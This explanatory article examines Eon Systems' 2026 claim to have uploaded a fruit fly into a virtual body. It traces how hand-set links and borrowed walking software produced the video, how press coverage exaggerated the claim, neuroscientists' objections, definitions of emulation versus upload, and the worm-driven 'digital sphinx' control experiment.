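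Eon uses the visual model to predict how the fly's visual neurons would respond to the virtual scene and feeds those predictions into the corresponding neurons of the brain model. Eon reports that stimulating neurons that detect approaching objects activates escape neurons in the brain model, but the signal stops there, which is one reason the visual activity remains "decorative".

Wang-Chen and colleagues had already used the visual model in 2024 to make one virtual fly follow another. Their software compared the activity of 34 types of visual neuron with the same neurons' activity in an empty arena, used the differences to locate the other fly, and converted its position into the two numbers that control walking. Hand-written rules connected the neurons to the legs in that case too, but what the fly saw did change where it went.

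### What was trained and what was set by hand

Accounts differ on whether Eon trained the connection between brain and body. The Transmitter reported that the company used deep reinforcement learning (trial-and-error training of an artificial neural network) to connect the parts. In its post, Eon mentions reinforcement learning as one way to link descending neurons to movements, but says it set its own links by hand.

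Eon's version is more likely to be right because it comes from the people who built the fly, and they had little reason to call their choices somewhat arbitrary if they weren't. The Transmitter does not attribute its statement to anyone at Eon, and it may have confused Eon's method with that of the "digital sphinx", the main subject of its article. That simulation did use deep reinforcement learning to make a worm's connectome drive a fly's body. Readers would need to see Eon's code to be certain, and Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, complained to The Transmitter that Eon had not published the specifics.

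Eon's claim that the walking controllers were "trained to imitate the walking behavior of the fly" is also questionable, because the published NeuroMechFly controllers replay recorded steps according to hand-written rules. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-body physics simulation of fruit fly locomotion*, call the low-level walking controller "heuristically designed". Wang-Chen and colleagues did use reinforcement learning, but for a separate task, training a small network to steer around an obstacle toward a smell.

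The phrase "trained to imitate" better describes the virtual fly that Vaxenburg's team built. According to Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* (2024), its controller is a neural network that learned to walk and fly from recordings of real flies. Eon says it did not use that model. Eon may have trained something while modifying the NeuroMechFly controllers or adding grooming and feeding, but its post gives no details of any such training.

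### The steering wheel and the pedals

Eon compares its descending neurons to the controls of a car. Anyone who knows the positions of the steering wheel, accelerator and brake can predict a lot about where the car will go without simulating the engine. This is a reasonable defence of the method, because a researcher testing whether the brain model turns the fly toward food needs to know which way it steers but doesn't need the angle of each knee.

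The comparison is less helpful for judging the video, because the leg movements that viewers admired belong to the car and the brain model is at most the driver. Car makers also know how far the wheels turn when the driver moves the steering wheel, but Eon had to guess how far its fly should turn when DNa02 fires.

Eon leaves out the nerve cord, which in a living fly drives the legs and sends information about them back to the brain. None of the sensory inputs in Eon's post gives the brain model information about where the legs are. Wang-Chen and colleagues found that their virtual fly could follow another fly on flat ground without such information, but on uneven ground it needed signals from its legs to keep its head steady and track the fly in front.

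## How the press and social media described the fly

Eon published no technical description of the fly until 10 March, three days after the video appeared. Until then, viewers had to rely on Wissner-Gross's essay and Andregg's thread. Neither the thread nor the passages of the essay that news sites later quoted explain that the virtual body could already walk. Much of the coverage drew on this early material even after Eon had published its better description.

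### From X to the news sites

Robert Hart described the early spread for The Verge. AI-themed accounts on X and Reddit reposted the clips and repeated the captions as fact. Then Elon Musk wrote "wow", the longevity influencer Bryan Johnson wrote "this is amazing", and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis called the fly "a living being…online". Musk's post brought the clip to a huge audience. Content farms then repackaged the posts as news. *A Fruit Fly's Brain Was Copied Into a Computer. So What?* (2026) reports that people on the Chinese internet presented the fly as a consciousness upload and a form of digital immortality.

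The claim also reached more academic readers through *A Fly Has Been Uploaded* (2026), a post on the widely read economics blog Marginal Revolution. The post argued that "this is not a simulation" because the virtual world activates the fly's sensors and its neurons respond. But Eon's fly is a simulation in any ordinary sense, since a flight simulator also responds to its inputs. The post did warn that the work was unpublished, which most news sites left out.

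Al Bawaba ran its report early on 10 March under a headline that began with "Humans are next" in quotation marks, but nobody in the article says this. The closest statement is Wissner-Gross's, that Eon would attempt mouse and human brains next. Al Bawaba also reversed his best-known line. He had written that the video showed neither an animation nor a reinforcement learning policy, but Al Bawaba reported him as saying that it was a reinforcement learning policy.

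Later that day, Torre News' *Scientists complete first-ever 'virtual brain upload'* (2026) quoted Andregg as saying that the fly reached 91% accuracy with "no hand-tuning, no additional learning algorithms". Eon's technical post, dated the same day, contradicts him on hand-tuning, at least for the fly in the video, whose brain and body the team had linked by hand. The brain model alone also has one fitted constant.

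The Decoder, also online by 10 March, was more careful. It put "Startup claims" in the headline, cited Wissner-Gross's Substack essay as its source and pointed out that the new part, the link from brain to body, had not been released. But it relied on Wissner-Gross when it wrongly credited Eon, rather than FlyWire, with mapping the fly's wiring from electron microscope data.

### Futurism's article

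Futurism published Victor Tangermann's article on 15 March, five days after Eon's technical post. The headline was "Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body", with the label "Fly Neo" above it, after the hero of *The Matrix*. Tangermann wrote in the article that a company "claims" to have simulated the fly's neurons and let the insect roam in a "Matrix-like" environment. Anyone who saw only the headline got a much stronger claim than the one he made in the article.

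Much of the article is accurate. Tangermann traced the brain model to the 2024 *Nature* paper and quoted it correctly. He credited FlyWire with the connectome and engineers at EPFL with the virtual body, so an attentive reader could tell that Eon had combined parts made elsewhere. He also noted that a mouse brain has over 500 times as many neurons as a fly's, that Eon had "tons of work to do", and that emulating a human brain might be impossible.

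He was less careful with the company's claims about its own results. He gave the 95% figure without attribution and applied it to "the simulated fly". He could have caught the mistake from the passage of Wissner-Gross's essay that Human Progress reprinted, where the sentence after the figure describes the 2024 model as "disembodied".

Tangermann also quoted the phrase "not an animation" without comment, though it is half right. A physics engine calculates how the fly's body moves, so nobody drew its motion frame by frame. But the published walking controller replays steps recorded from a real fly, which is close to what a video game developer would call an animation.

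He challenged Wissner-Gross only on the mouse, which he thought would be exceedingly hard to emulate because of its number of neurons. That is a fair point, but he treated the fly as finished and size as the only remaining problem, when Eon's engineers had already written that the fly was a work in progress.

Every quotation from Eon in the article comes from Wissner-Gross, and Tangermann quoted no outside scientist on the demonstration. He did not mention the body controllers, the hand-set links or the "decorative" vision, all of which Eon had described five days earlier. He also did not mention that the fly cannot form long-term memories, which Andregg had admitted in his thread a week before the article. Readers could not have learned from the article that the virtual fly would also walk if somebody typed in the two numbers its walking controller needs.

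### What the Matrix image suggests

In *The Matrix*, machines keep people in pods and feed their brains a simulated world, which the people take for real. The comparison with Eon's fly is misleading, except that software does generate both the fly's surroundings and what it senses of them.

Eon built the virtual fly from parts that come from different flies, and Hart described it in The Verge as a composite of several animals. The comparison to Neo, a particular man with a past, wrongly suggests that a particular fly went into the computer.

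People in the Matrix see their world in convincing detail and can learn in it, whereas Eon's fly makes almost no use of what it sees and cannot learn.

The headline's phrase "Upload to Matrix" also confuses two ideas. The characters in *The Matrix* keep their biological brains, which nobody copies, whereas uploading means making a copy that no longer needs the original. The phrase leaves readers picturing an animal that wakes up inside a machine.

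Tangermann went further and asked whether humans might be more sophisticated versions of Eon's fly, crawling around in a larger sandbox. People have debated that idea for decades, and Eon's fly, which walks using borrowed software, adds little to the debate.

When the newsletter ISPR Presence News reposted Tangermann's article, it changed the headline to "Researchers upload model of fly's brain to Matrix". Adding "model of" made the headline much more accurate. But the newsletter's introduction said that the researchers had watched the model match a real fly's behaviour, and Eon has published no such comparison.

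### Did Futurism report an illusion?

The Carboncopies Foundation singled out Futurism for "entirely uncritical reporting" that mistook illusion for reality. In its view, the movements that impressed Futurism came from a pre-programmed body model, not the connectome.

As proof, the foundation quoted a single sentence, in which Tangermann describes the insect stretching its legs, rubbing its front feet together and drinking. The sentence is weak evidence because Tangermann is only describing what is on the screen, not what causes the movements, and he even calls the insect "crudely animated". "Entirely uncritical" is also too strong, since he attributes the article's main claim to the company and doubts that the method will ever reach humans.

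The charge is still mostly right, and other parts of the article support it better. Tangermann quoted, without qualification, Wissner-Gross's statement that the emulated brain's "own circuit dynamics" drove the behaviours. He followed it with a description of motor commands flowing from the connectome to a body that executes them. Readers would naturally conclude that the brain model was moving the legs. Tangermann never said so himself, but he gave them no reason to think otherwise, although by 15 March he could have found one on Eon's own website.

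### How the story changed in the retelling

The Carboncopies Foundation also warned that click-driven reporting could drown out later corrections by experts. The reuse of Futurism's article suggests that this concern was justified. Fanatical Futurist (2026) copied long stretches of it almost word for word and added a summary saying that Eon had "re-created a fly's brain" and put the fly into a virtual world. On 17 March the cryptocurrency site ForkLog published a rewrite, *Researchers Upload Simulated Fly Brain into a 'Matrix'*, that kept the Matrix reference but dropped the word "claims". It also repeated Tangermann's mistaken statement that researchers at DeepMind had modelled a fly's neural pathways in 2025. In that work, Vaxenburg and colleagues trained an artificial network to move a virtual body; they did not model the fly's own circuits.

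Other sites made stronger claims that did not come from Futurism. In *Scientists Upload Complete Fruit Fly Brain to Digital Body*, Barrientos wrote in Gadget Review that the fly walks and grooms "exactly like its biological counterpart". He attributed its gait to "inherited biological programming", but the walking controller produces the gait. He also wrote that scrambling the wiring cut "behavioral accuracy" to 1%. That figure seems to come from Shiu's shuffling test, which concerned a single feeding neuron, not walking or grooming.

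The 95% figure changed meaning as people repeated it. It probably began as the brain model's score in the 2024 screen of cell types, and Wissner-Gross and Futurism each exaggerated it slightly. By April, Wright was reporting in Gizmodo, in *Could This AI-Simulated Brain Lead to Human Mind-Uploading?*, that, according to Eon, an AI algorithm matched the firing of the virtual neurons to that of a real fly's neurons with 95% accuracy. Wright was otherwise sceptical of Eon's plans, but this description is mistaken, because nobody has recorded every neuron in a behaving fly to compare with the model.

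*Scientists just uploaded a fly's brain into a computer*, from the entertainment site We Got This Covered, compared the fly to the dystopian series *Black Mirror* and said that it began to move "without any instructions to do so". Near the end, it quotes a YouTube commenter who said the fly's eating looked like a looped animation. Nobody outside Eon can confirm this without the code, but the commenter was asking how much of the movement came from the brain, which Futurism never did.

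### Reports that looked beyond Eon's account

Improve the News' *Fruit Fly Brain Model Walks, Feeds Inside a Computer* (2026) set out a "techno-optimist" and a "techno-skeptic" narrative side by side. The pairing is less balanced than it looks, because the sceptical narrative's main points, that the scan lacked the motor neurons and that the model cannot learn, are caveats from Andregg's own thread. The optimistic narrative includes the claim that the fly responded "just like the real thing", which nobody had tested.

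The technology magazine Mindplex first responded to the video with a "Wow!" On 16 March it published *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* (2026), which works through Eon's technical post and quotes a company adviser who had urged Eon not to say "uploaded". The article agrees that the word was overhype but still considers the experiment worth celebrating. Unlike most reports, it explains that lower-level controllers handle the walking, but it also says that the fly uses its visual pathways to navigate, which Eon's post contradicts.

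The Verge published Hart's "No, this is not a fly uploaded to a computer" on the same day. Unlike the earlier reporters, Hart asked Andregg for details, took the answers to five outside academics, then went back to Andregg with their criticism. He also wrote that he did not know what "91% behavior accuracy" meant, although he had spent much of a master's degree studying animal behaviour. The academics rejected the claim, and their serious scientific objections changed the story from a breakthrough to a dispute. But Hart did not explain that the virtual body comes with its own walking software, which is why the fly in the video looks so lifelike.

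The Transmitter, a news site for neuroscientists, addressed that question directly. Its article about the worm-driven "digital sphinx" quoted Turaga's remark that any random network might produce a walking fly if connected to NeuroMechFly in the same way. When the site asked Shiu for a response, he gave up much of the position that Andregg was defending. The article's statement that Eon used deep reinforcement learning is probably wrong, though.

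| Outlet | Date in 2026 | People quoted from outside Eon | Explains that the body has its own walking software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Bawaba | 10 March | Users of X | No |
| Torre News | 10 March | None | No |
| The Decoder | By 10 March | None | No |
| Eon's technical post | 10 March | | Yes |
| Futurism | 15 March | None | No |
| Mindplex | 16 March | A podcaster; otherwise advisers to Eon | Yes |
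| The Verge | 16 March | Five academics | No |
| ForkLog | 17 March | None | No |
| Gizmodo | April | Two neuroscientists, on consciousness | No |
| The Transmitter | April | Four neuroscientists | In effect, through Turaga's remark |

The first three outlets have an excuse, because they had little to work from besides Eon's posts on X and Substack, but Futurism, ForkLog and Gizmodo could all have read the technical post.

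### Science fiction and the size of the audience

Shiu told The Transmitter that the company partly wanted to get the work out of science fiction. By that measure, the launch went badly. Journalists explained the fly by referring to *The Matrix* and *Black Mirror*, and hardly mentioned the detail that would have made it look like ordinary research, which is that the brain model chooses among movements that other software performs.

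Eon's defenders can point to the size of its audience. *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, one of the most critical essays about the demonstration, concedes that a careful post would probably have reached only "a few hundred neuroscientists", while "We've uploaded a fruit fly" reached millions. It adds that start-ups need investment, which follows excitement. The few hundred is a guess, but the point is reasonable and explains why a company might choose the word "uploaded", though it is a weaker defence of using it. Those millions of people mostly learned that somebody had uploaded a fly, and the essay argues that a caveat in a blog post few will read cannot undo that.

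Some scientists came to think the publicity needed an answer in the research literature. One reviewer for the journal *eLife* said the main purpose of *The digital sphinx*, the paper on the worm-driven fly, was to dispel "grandiose claims made in the mainstream press" by Eon. The claims had actually started on X and Substack.

In September, when hobbyists began making simulated flies play video games, Mineault still felt the need to write "we have not uploaded flies". The 91% figure was still circulating in December, when Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) used it to promote an article about the "uploaded fly". The article makes clear that the fly cannot remember anything. It also says that none of the fly's motion "is a recording", although the published walking controller replays recorded steps.

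## What neuroscientists said, and whether the fly counts as an upload

Kenneth Hayworth, one of Eon's advisers, warned the company not to say it had uploaded a fly, and he objected publicly when Eon said so anyway. He is president of the Brain Preservation Foundation and has long argued for preserving people's brains in the hope of uploading them later. The foundation's biographical page, *Kenneth Hayworth*, also lists him as a senior scientist at Janelia, where he works on imaging larger volumes of brain tissue.

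In his first response, quoted by Mindplex, he said he had told Eon not to claim an upload without "damn good evidence", and he asked to see the publication that contained it. Robin Hanson, an economist who advises Eon, reposted the comment. A repost is weaker than a statement of his own, but it shows he was willing to spread a public rebuke of the company. Anders Sandberg, another adviser, was friendlier and said he looked forward to learning what worked and what didn't.

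Hayworth then wrote in a longer statement that he expects fly researchers to publish a paper one day that truthfully reports an uploaded fly, with a video much like Eon's. In that video, more than 100,000 simulated neurons would behave as they do in a living fly. He wrote that the main thing the field lacks is a catalogue of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, which could take decades to complete. He accused Eon of trying to "steal that future victory and take its valor for their own".

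Hayworth objected that Eon had announced a result that the published models it used cannot yet produce. Some readers found this petty, since scientists publish their work so that others, including companies, can build on it, but he wasn't objecting to Eon's use of the models. His charge that Eon made the announcement to attract naive investors is harder to assess. The company was starting to raise money, but that doesn't prove Andregg chose the word for that reason.

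The fly also came up that month at COSYNE, an annual meeting of computational neuroscientists. One attendee wrote online that it had met with little enthusiasm there. The Transmitter reports that after Eon's video came out, Brunton rushed to add her worm-driven fly to her COSYNE talk. Her colleague Tuthill said they saw their role as "calming the waters".

The critics complained that Eon had not published its methods, had not compared its fly with real ones, and had been wrong to call the simulation an upload.

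### No paper and no code

Eon had put a technical post online before The Verge published its article, but the scientists in the article wanted much more information. Shahab Bakhtiari, who leads a systems neuroscience and AI laboratory at the University of Montreal, said the post "remains insufficient to fully validate the claims". He had expected a technical report with the software, code and simulation environments, so that other scientists could reproduce the fly. Alexander Bates, who studies fly brains at Harvard Medical School, said Eon had "under-delivered" and that a claim of this size needed a full account of the method.

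In August a reviewer of *The digital sphinx* made the same complaint in *eLife*. The reviewer wrote that Eon's claims had come without a paper, preprint or code repository, so Brunton's team had to argue against "an undefined target" and choose its own task and training method. The complaint is slightly unfair, because the brain model's code was already online, as The Decoder had noted in March, but outsiders still lacked the link between brain and body.

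Eon could largely answer this complaint by releasing the code used for the video. The complaint doesn't mean the fly is fake. Eon's post describes a plausible way to build what the video shows, and scientists mostly objected to how much the company had claimed for it.

### No comparison with real flies

With the code, outsiders could rerun the virtual fly, but they would still need to test whether it behaves like a real fly. Bates wanted Eon to evaluate its behaviour against real data using "clearly defined metrics", and pointed out that the technical post still did not explain the 91% figure.

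This is harder to fix than the missing code. One scientist who trained in a fly motor-control laboratory wrote that researchers have reasonable data on flies' decisions but much less on how they move their limbs. Even where recordings exist, it is unclear how to measure how well a simulated fly matches them. Eon could have started with decisions, where the data are better.

Bates added, "Also, the fly does not fly." Mindplex attributes this to the FlyWire map, which does not include the motor neurons for the legs and wings. That can't be the whole reason, because Eon's fly walks without those neurons. Eon could have borrowed flight from Vaxenburg's virtual fly, much as it borrowed walking from NeuroMechFly. Adding flight this way would have made the video more impressive without revealing anything more about the brain.

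### The wrong word

Even with published code and a good match to real behaviour, the fly might not be an upload. Bates told The Verge that he understood why a company might want strong framing to raise money, but that the description "real uploaded animal" was not credible. The *eLife* reviewer called Eon's use of the term "brain uploading" deceptive.

Aran Nayebi, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, said that Eon was "not even close" to capturing the fly's full brain. According to Hart's summary in The Verge, his reason was that the model shows connections but not neurotransmitters or the strength of connections. Taken literally, this is an overstatement, because Shiu's model includes rough estimates of both in place of measurements. Nayebi also said that the motor system was not a "true upload", which is clearly correct, since Eon left out the nerve cord.

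*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* suggests that Eon could have described its work as the first closed loop to join brain and body models constrained by a connectome, and says that nobody in fly neuroscience would have objected. This is probably too optimistic, because Bates and Bakhtiari would still have wanted to see the methods. But they would have had less reason to demand so much evidence, since Bates tied his demand to the size of the claim.

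### Model, simulation, emulation and upload

People in the dispute used several words for computer versions of a fly, and each makes a different claim:

| Term | What it claims | Definition from |
|---|---|---|
| Model or simulation | The program captures some of the fly's behaviour, with significant simplifications | *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* |
| Emulation | The program reproduces all relevant behaviours of the original by recreating its internal dynamics at some level of detail | Carboncopies Foundation |
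| Upload | The program carries over the identity of a particular fly, so that what runs on the computer is in some sense that fly | *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* |

The Carboncopies Foundation admits that its definition of emulation is loose, because which behaviours are relevant depends on the purpose. A program that emulates one circuit in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, has to reproduce only what that circuit does. For a whole brain, the foundation counts cognitive processes as the relevant behaviour, so reaching a piece of banana is not enough. Nobody yet knows how much biological detail reproducing those processes requires.

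*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), which Shiu co-wrote, uses a looser definition. It distinguishes an emulation, which is meant to recreate the brain's internal architecture that then generates the behaviour, from a simulation, which is meant only to match the behaviour. Under its definition, a "brain emulation model" can be any program that mimics how a brain works, for instance by replicating the connections between neurons and their electrical activity. Shiu's brain model fits that description but falls well short of the report's stricter category, "biologically faithful" emulation, which also requires detailed electrical modelling, different cell types and chemical signalling.

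Wissner-Gross's phrase "whole-brain emulation" is therefore defensible if it refers to the brain model and uses the loosest definition. But that definition depends on what the builders are aiming for, and they may not achieve it. The report's executive summary, reproduced in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, likewise calls an emulation a model that "aims to match" a brain's components and dynamics. Carboncopies' wording is more useful for judging a finished fly because it requires the program to reproduce the relevant behaviour. Eon's fly does not do this, if only because it cannot learn. None of these definitions of emulation would make it an upload.

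### Consoles, weather and a three-line script

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* presents a console emulator and a weather simulation as opposites, but Carboncopies lists global weather among the systems that people might emulate. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the simulation is for. A good weather program may reproduce all the physics needed to predict tomorrow's temperature, but not enough to predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year. A claim to have emulated something is therefore incomplete without a list of which behaviours have to match and for how long, and Eon's announcements gave neither.

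The console is also an unusually easy case because engineers designed its chips, and the same inputs should produce the same outputs every time. A living fly might turn left on one visit to an arena and right on the next, so it would be unreasonable to expect an emulation to match it second by second. A fairer standard is that the emulation should differ from the fly no more than the fly differs from itself from one visit to the next. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional tests to guide complex "fidelity" tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, set a similar goal for a simulated human brain, which they think could in principle "behave indistinguishably from the biological original".

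Similar behaviour is not enough for an emulation, though. In the essay's thought experiment, Eon's brain model is replaced with a short script that makes the fly groom if there is dust, feed if there is sugar, and otherwise walk forward. The video would look much the same. The script would simulate those behaviours, but it could not be an emulation because nothing in it corresponds to a fly's neurons.

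Unlike such a script, Eon's brain model has neurons that a researcher can silence to get predictions to check in a living fly, as Shiu's team did with feeding. But that advantage comes from the brain model's earlier tests, and viewers cannot see it in the video.

### One fly, several flies and 10,000 flies

Even a flawless emulation might not be an upload. Hart asked in The Verge which organism Eon could have uploaded, given that its fly combines data from different animals. The best candidate is the female whose brain FlyWire mapped, since the wiring is hers, but the virtual body's shape and steps did not come from her. According to Carboncopies, the visual model does not describe any one fly's visual system. The model's builders made a template by sampling many copies of the same small circuit in the connectome.

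A model built from mixed data like this could still emulate a typical fly because, as Mineault notes, the wiring of the brain is very similar from one fly to the next. If the model responded as fruit flies generally do, it could be an excellent emulation of the species. But it would not be an upload, because it would not carry over any particular fly's memories and habits.

Hart argues that even if somebody copied one fly perfectly and ran the copy 10,000 times, the result would be "a copy, not an upload". As an argument about the word "upload", this is weak, because uploading a photo also makes a copy and usually leaves the original on the phone.

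It is much stronger as a point about identity. The essay compares an uploaded fly to an uploaded photo, where the file is the photo. Having 10,000 copies of a photo causes no difficulty, since people don't care which one they open. But 10,000 copies of a fly would soon have different experiences and learn different things, so they could not all be the same animal, and none would have a better claim than the rest to be the original.

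A more modest definition avoids the problem by counting as an upload any emulation that carries over a particular animal's memories and dispositions. All 10,000 copies qualify when they start. Engineers can test them without settling the separate philosophical question of whether any of them is the original fly. The duplicates would even help scientists, who could put copies of the same animal into 10,000 different situations and compare what they did.

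### Uploading by degrees

Andregg answered the experts' criticism by arguing that uploading comes in levels, though he conceded that nobody yet knows how much biology a copy has to capture. He said there was "a lot more work to be done" to reach the level that people might want for themselves.

Aurelia Song, who helped found Eon and now advises it, offered a more careful version of this defence on LessWrong. She called the fly a "partial upload", not a full one, and compared the brain model's control of the body to a person controlling a video game character. Song, who also runs the brain-preservation company Nectome, greatly respects Hayworth but thought he was judging a one-line post as if it were a scientific paper. Her reply would be fair if Andregg had not also called the fly "a real uploaded animal" later in the thread and stood by the claim when Hart asked him directly.

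The essay objects that if uploading comes in levels, Shiu's 2024 brain model would also count as a partial upload, even before Eon gave it a body. So would the visual model and any other neuroscience model that uses data about how neurons connect. "Upload" would then no longer distinguish a copied animal from ordinary research.

Andregg could accept this and say that the 2024 model was a partial upload, but then the announcement would report little new about uploading. Eon added a virtual body and hand-made links, neither of which copied any more of a fly's brain. On a scale that measures how much of the animal is in the computer, the March 2026 fly would score about the same as the 2024 model.

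A low-fidelity emulation shouldn't be called an upload, even though fidelity can reasonably be treated as a matter of degree. Eon's critics at the Carboncopies Foundation agree that it comes in degrees, and they expect future builders of human emulations to make different compromises between quality and cost. Wissner-Gross compared the fly to a self-driving car at level one or two, but a carmaker that sold such a car as "driverless" would mislead its customers.

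Treating uploading as a matter of degree also assumes that a slightly worse copy will behave slightly less like the original. Readers debated this in the comments on the LessWrong essay. One was optimistic because artificial neural networks often keep working after engineers remove connections, round off numbers or add noise. Brains evolved to work in noisy conditions, so they might tolerate an imperfect copy just as well.

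A sceptical reader replied that rounding produces many small, mostly independent errors, which a network can absorb, but that leaving out a chemical signal can push the whole system in one direction. The reader's example was LSD, since about a microgram in the brain can greatly change how a person thinks and perceives. The optimist answered that LSD has visible effects even on small groups of neurons in a dish, so tests on small samples would catch that kind of error.

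The sceptic has the stronger argument about degrees, since a model could include nearly all of the biology and still go badly wrong because one signal is missing. But the optimist's answer suggests that levels could be meaningful if they were defined by the tests a copy passes instead of how much biology it contains.

Of Shiu's two alternatives, "digital twin" still suggests too much. Engineers often use the term for a model of a particular machine, such as one jet engine, that they keep up to date with measurements from that machine, and Eon's fly has no living counterpart. "Embodied model" is accurate, but an announcement that used it would not have reached millions of people.

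### What remains when only the brain is copied

Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, objects to the phrase "uploaded animal" however good the copy is. He told The Verge that nobody should ever use it, because Eon is aiming for whole-brain emulation, which leaves out the rest of the animal.

Tom McClelland, a philosopher at the University of Cambridge, was a little more generous. He said the rest of a fly's biology matters to its behaviour, so Eon had "at best" uploaded some of the fly's mind and thereby some of the fly. This sounds like Song's "partial upload", but McClelland was setting an upper limit and did not endorse Eon's claim.

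Birch's objection also counts against the essay's own standard, that an uploaded fly should be able to do everything the original could. A female fly can digest fruit and lay eggs, and no copy of her brain will do either. "Upload" makes more sense if it refers to the fly's mind, meaning what she remembers and how she would respond.

The rest of the body would still matter, because some of a fly's behavior depends on it. Hunger, for example, depends on signals about food and energy reserves. A brain emulation would need a source of the signals that a gut sends to the brain, though not a simulated gut that digests food. None of the inputs to the brain model that Eon describes indicates whether the fly has eaten.

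### What a real fly emulation would have to do

Carboncopies argues that builders should judge an emulation by how closely it corresponds to the original, not by how well it performs a task, which is the usual standard for AI. By that standard, a virtual fly that found food faster than any living fly would be a worse emulation than one that got lost as often as real flies do.

No agreed list of tests exists. Carboncopies and the essay between them propose four main criteria, and the tests below are ways to apply them:

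| Criterion | A possible test | Eon's fly |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity matches a living fly's | Turn the fly and see whether activity moves through its compass circuit as it should | Eon has reported no such test |
| Behaviour depends on internal state | Offer the same sugar to a hungry fly and a full one | Hunger and other states are largely missing |
| The fly copes with novel situations as a real one would | Present unplanned combinations of cues and compare its choices with real flies' | Eon has published no comparison |
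| The copy has an individual's memories | Train a fly, scan its brain and test the copy | Eon copied no known memories, and the fly cannot form long-term ones |

The compass is a good test because it is easy to check and hard to fake. Mineault explains that it is a physical ring of neurons in the fly's brain, and that activity moves around the ring as the fly turns, tracking the rotation. Mineault treats this activity as a sign of working memory because the fly is remembering a direction. A virtual fly could follow a taste to a banana without a compass, so watching its body would not show whether the circuit worked.

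Carboncopies also suggests looking for the rhythms of central pattern generators, circuits that produce repetitive movements. This test suits Eon's model less well, because the circuits that generate a fly's walking rhythm are in the nerve cord, which the model doesn't include.

Hayworth and Carboncopies both want the model's more than 100,000 neurons to fire as they would in a living fly. That may be the right goal, but nobody can yet record all those neurons in a behaving fly, so researchers would have to compare samples of neurons. According to the essay, this will probably take years of recording from single neurons with glass electrodes and imaging the brains of flies as they walk or groom.

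Eon Systems acknowledges that its model falls short most clearly in accounting for the fly's internal state. Real flies, the company writes in its post, respond differently to the same input depending on hunger, arousal, mating, egg-laying and what they have recently sensed. In Eon's model, sugar triggers the same kind of stimulation whether or not the fly has just eaten.

Novel situations matter because Eon's sandpit may be too simple to require decisions. Carboncopies suspects there is only one correct action at each moment: groom when there is dust, follow the food cue when there is one, eat on arrival. A better test would present the fly with dust and sugar at the same time, or a threat during a meal, and compare its choices with those of living flies. The three-line script would probably fail such a test because it always responds to dust first.

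An emulation also has to stay accurate over time. The essay says it should be possible to run an uploaded fly indefinitely. Without plasticity, a copy would begin to diverge from the original the first time the original would have learned something. So even an emulation of a typical fly must be able to learn, unless it only has to run for a few seconds.

Carboncopies lists an individual's memories alongside the compass and internal states, but an emulation of a typical fly could do without them. Memories instead test whether a particular fly has been uploaded. One of Song's critics on LessWrong proposed a clear way to do this, which is to teach a living fly one of the most sophisticated things a fly can learn, upload it, and see whether the upload does the same. The FlyWire fly can't be used for this test because she is dead and, without a record of what she had learned, there is nothing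 to compare a copy with.

In its technical post of 10 March, Eon said it was drafting its own framework for specifying the fidelity of brain emulations and uploads. It expected to share the framework for comment in the "medium-term future". As of early December 2026, Eon does not appear to have published it, so outsiders cannot tell what Andregg's levels are or which one the fly has reached.

A single accuracy figure would not be an adequate substitute. Carboncopies thinks fidelity is hard to define as one measure and has called for a minimum set of standardised tests. It is also developing a Brain Emulation Challenge for checking models, and has invited Eon to take part. Carboncopies has an interest in seeing its own approach adopted, but an outside test would still be more convincing than a scale that Eon wrote for itself. In 2025, the year before Eon announced its upload, Shiu attended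 a Carboncopies workshop on how to validate brain emulations.

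## Whether lifelike behaviour shows that the brain model works

Lifelike behaviour does not by itself show that the virtual fly's brain model works like a fly's brain. Bing Wen Brunton and John Tuthill, the fly-movement researchers whom Eon approached in 2025, think models of virtual animals often rely on the assumption that it does. In *The digital sphinx* they compare this reasoning to assuming that anything that looks and acts like a cat is a decent model of a cat.

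How good the inference is depends on what would happen with the wrong brain. In terms of probability, the strength of the evidence is a ratio:

P(lifelike behaviour, given an accurate brain model) / P(lifelike behaviour, given an inaccurate one)

An accurate brain model in a good virtual body would very probably behave in a lifelike way. If an inaccurate model would do so nearly as often, the ratio of the two probabilities is close to 1, and the video is hardly evidence that the model is accurate. Brunton's team looked into this by giving a virtual fly a brain that was certainly wrong.

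### A worm's brain in a fly's body

The team started work in December 2025, three months before Eon's video. They used the connectome of *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Most of the worm's neurons don't fire spikes, so the team gave each model neuron a level of activity that rises and falls smoothly. They based each connection's strength on the number of synapses and its sign on the neurotransmitter, much as Shiu's team had done for the fly.

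Brunton's team used the virtual fly body that Vaxenburg's team had built. It has 148 sensors, which measure the angles of the legs and body and how fast they change. Brunton's team fed these signals at random into the worm's 82 sensory neurons, regardless of whether a neuron normally senses touch, chemicals or posture. An artificial neural network called a decoder then reduced the activity of the worm's motor neurons to 16 numbers and turned those into commands for the 42 actuators that move the fly's six legs.

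The team trained only the decoder and left the worm's wiring and the random inputs unchanged. They used deep reinforcement learning, rewarding the decoder for matching the joint movements of real walking flies. The resulting "digital sphinx" walked with realistic joint angles and leg coordination.

Worms have no legs, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has in its whole nervous system. The team therefore called its model "biologically meaningless" and drew two lessons. The first is that training can make a model match an animal's behaviour even when the biology inside it is wrong. The second is that combining an accurate brain model with an accurate body is still meaningless if the link between them is unrealistic. The experiment directly supports the first lesson but doesn't really test the second, because the sphinx had the wrong brain as well as an unrealistic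 link.

The leg sensors help explain this result, because they constantly signal how far each leg has got through its step. The worm's neurons scramble this information but apparently preserve enough of it for the decoder to determine the next movement. Engineers use the same effect in reservoir computing. ESA's *The Connectome of a Fly as a Computational Reservoir* (2024) describes a reservoir as a pool of neurons, normally with random connections, that transforms an incoming signal and briefly holds it, so the system needs very little training. The same body had also already walked without a connectome.

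### What the reviewers found missing

*eLife* published the paper with three reviews in August 2026. Its editors called the evidence for the basic claim "solid". The reviewers agreed with the warning but thought the team had left the experiment unfinished.

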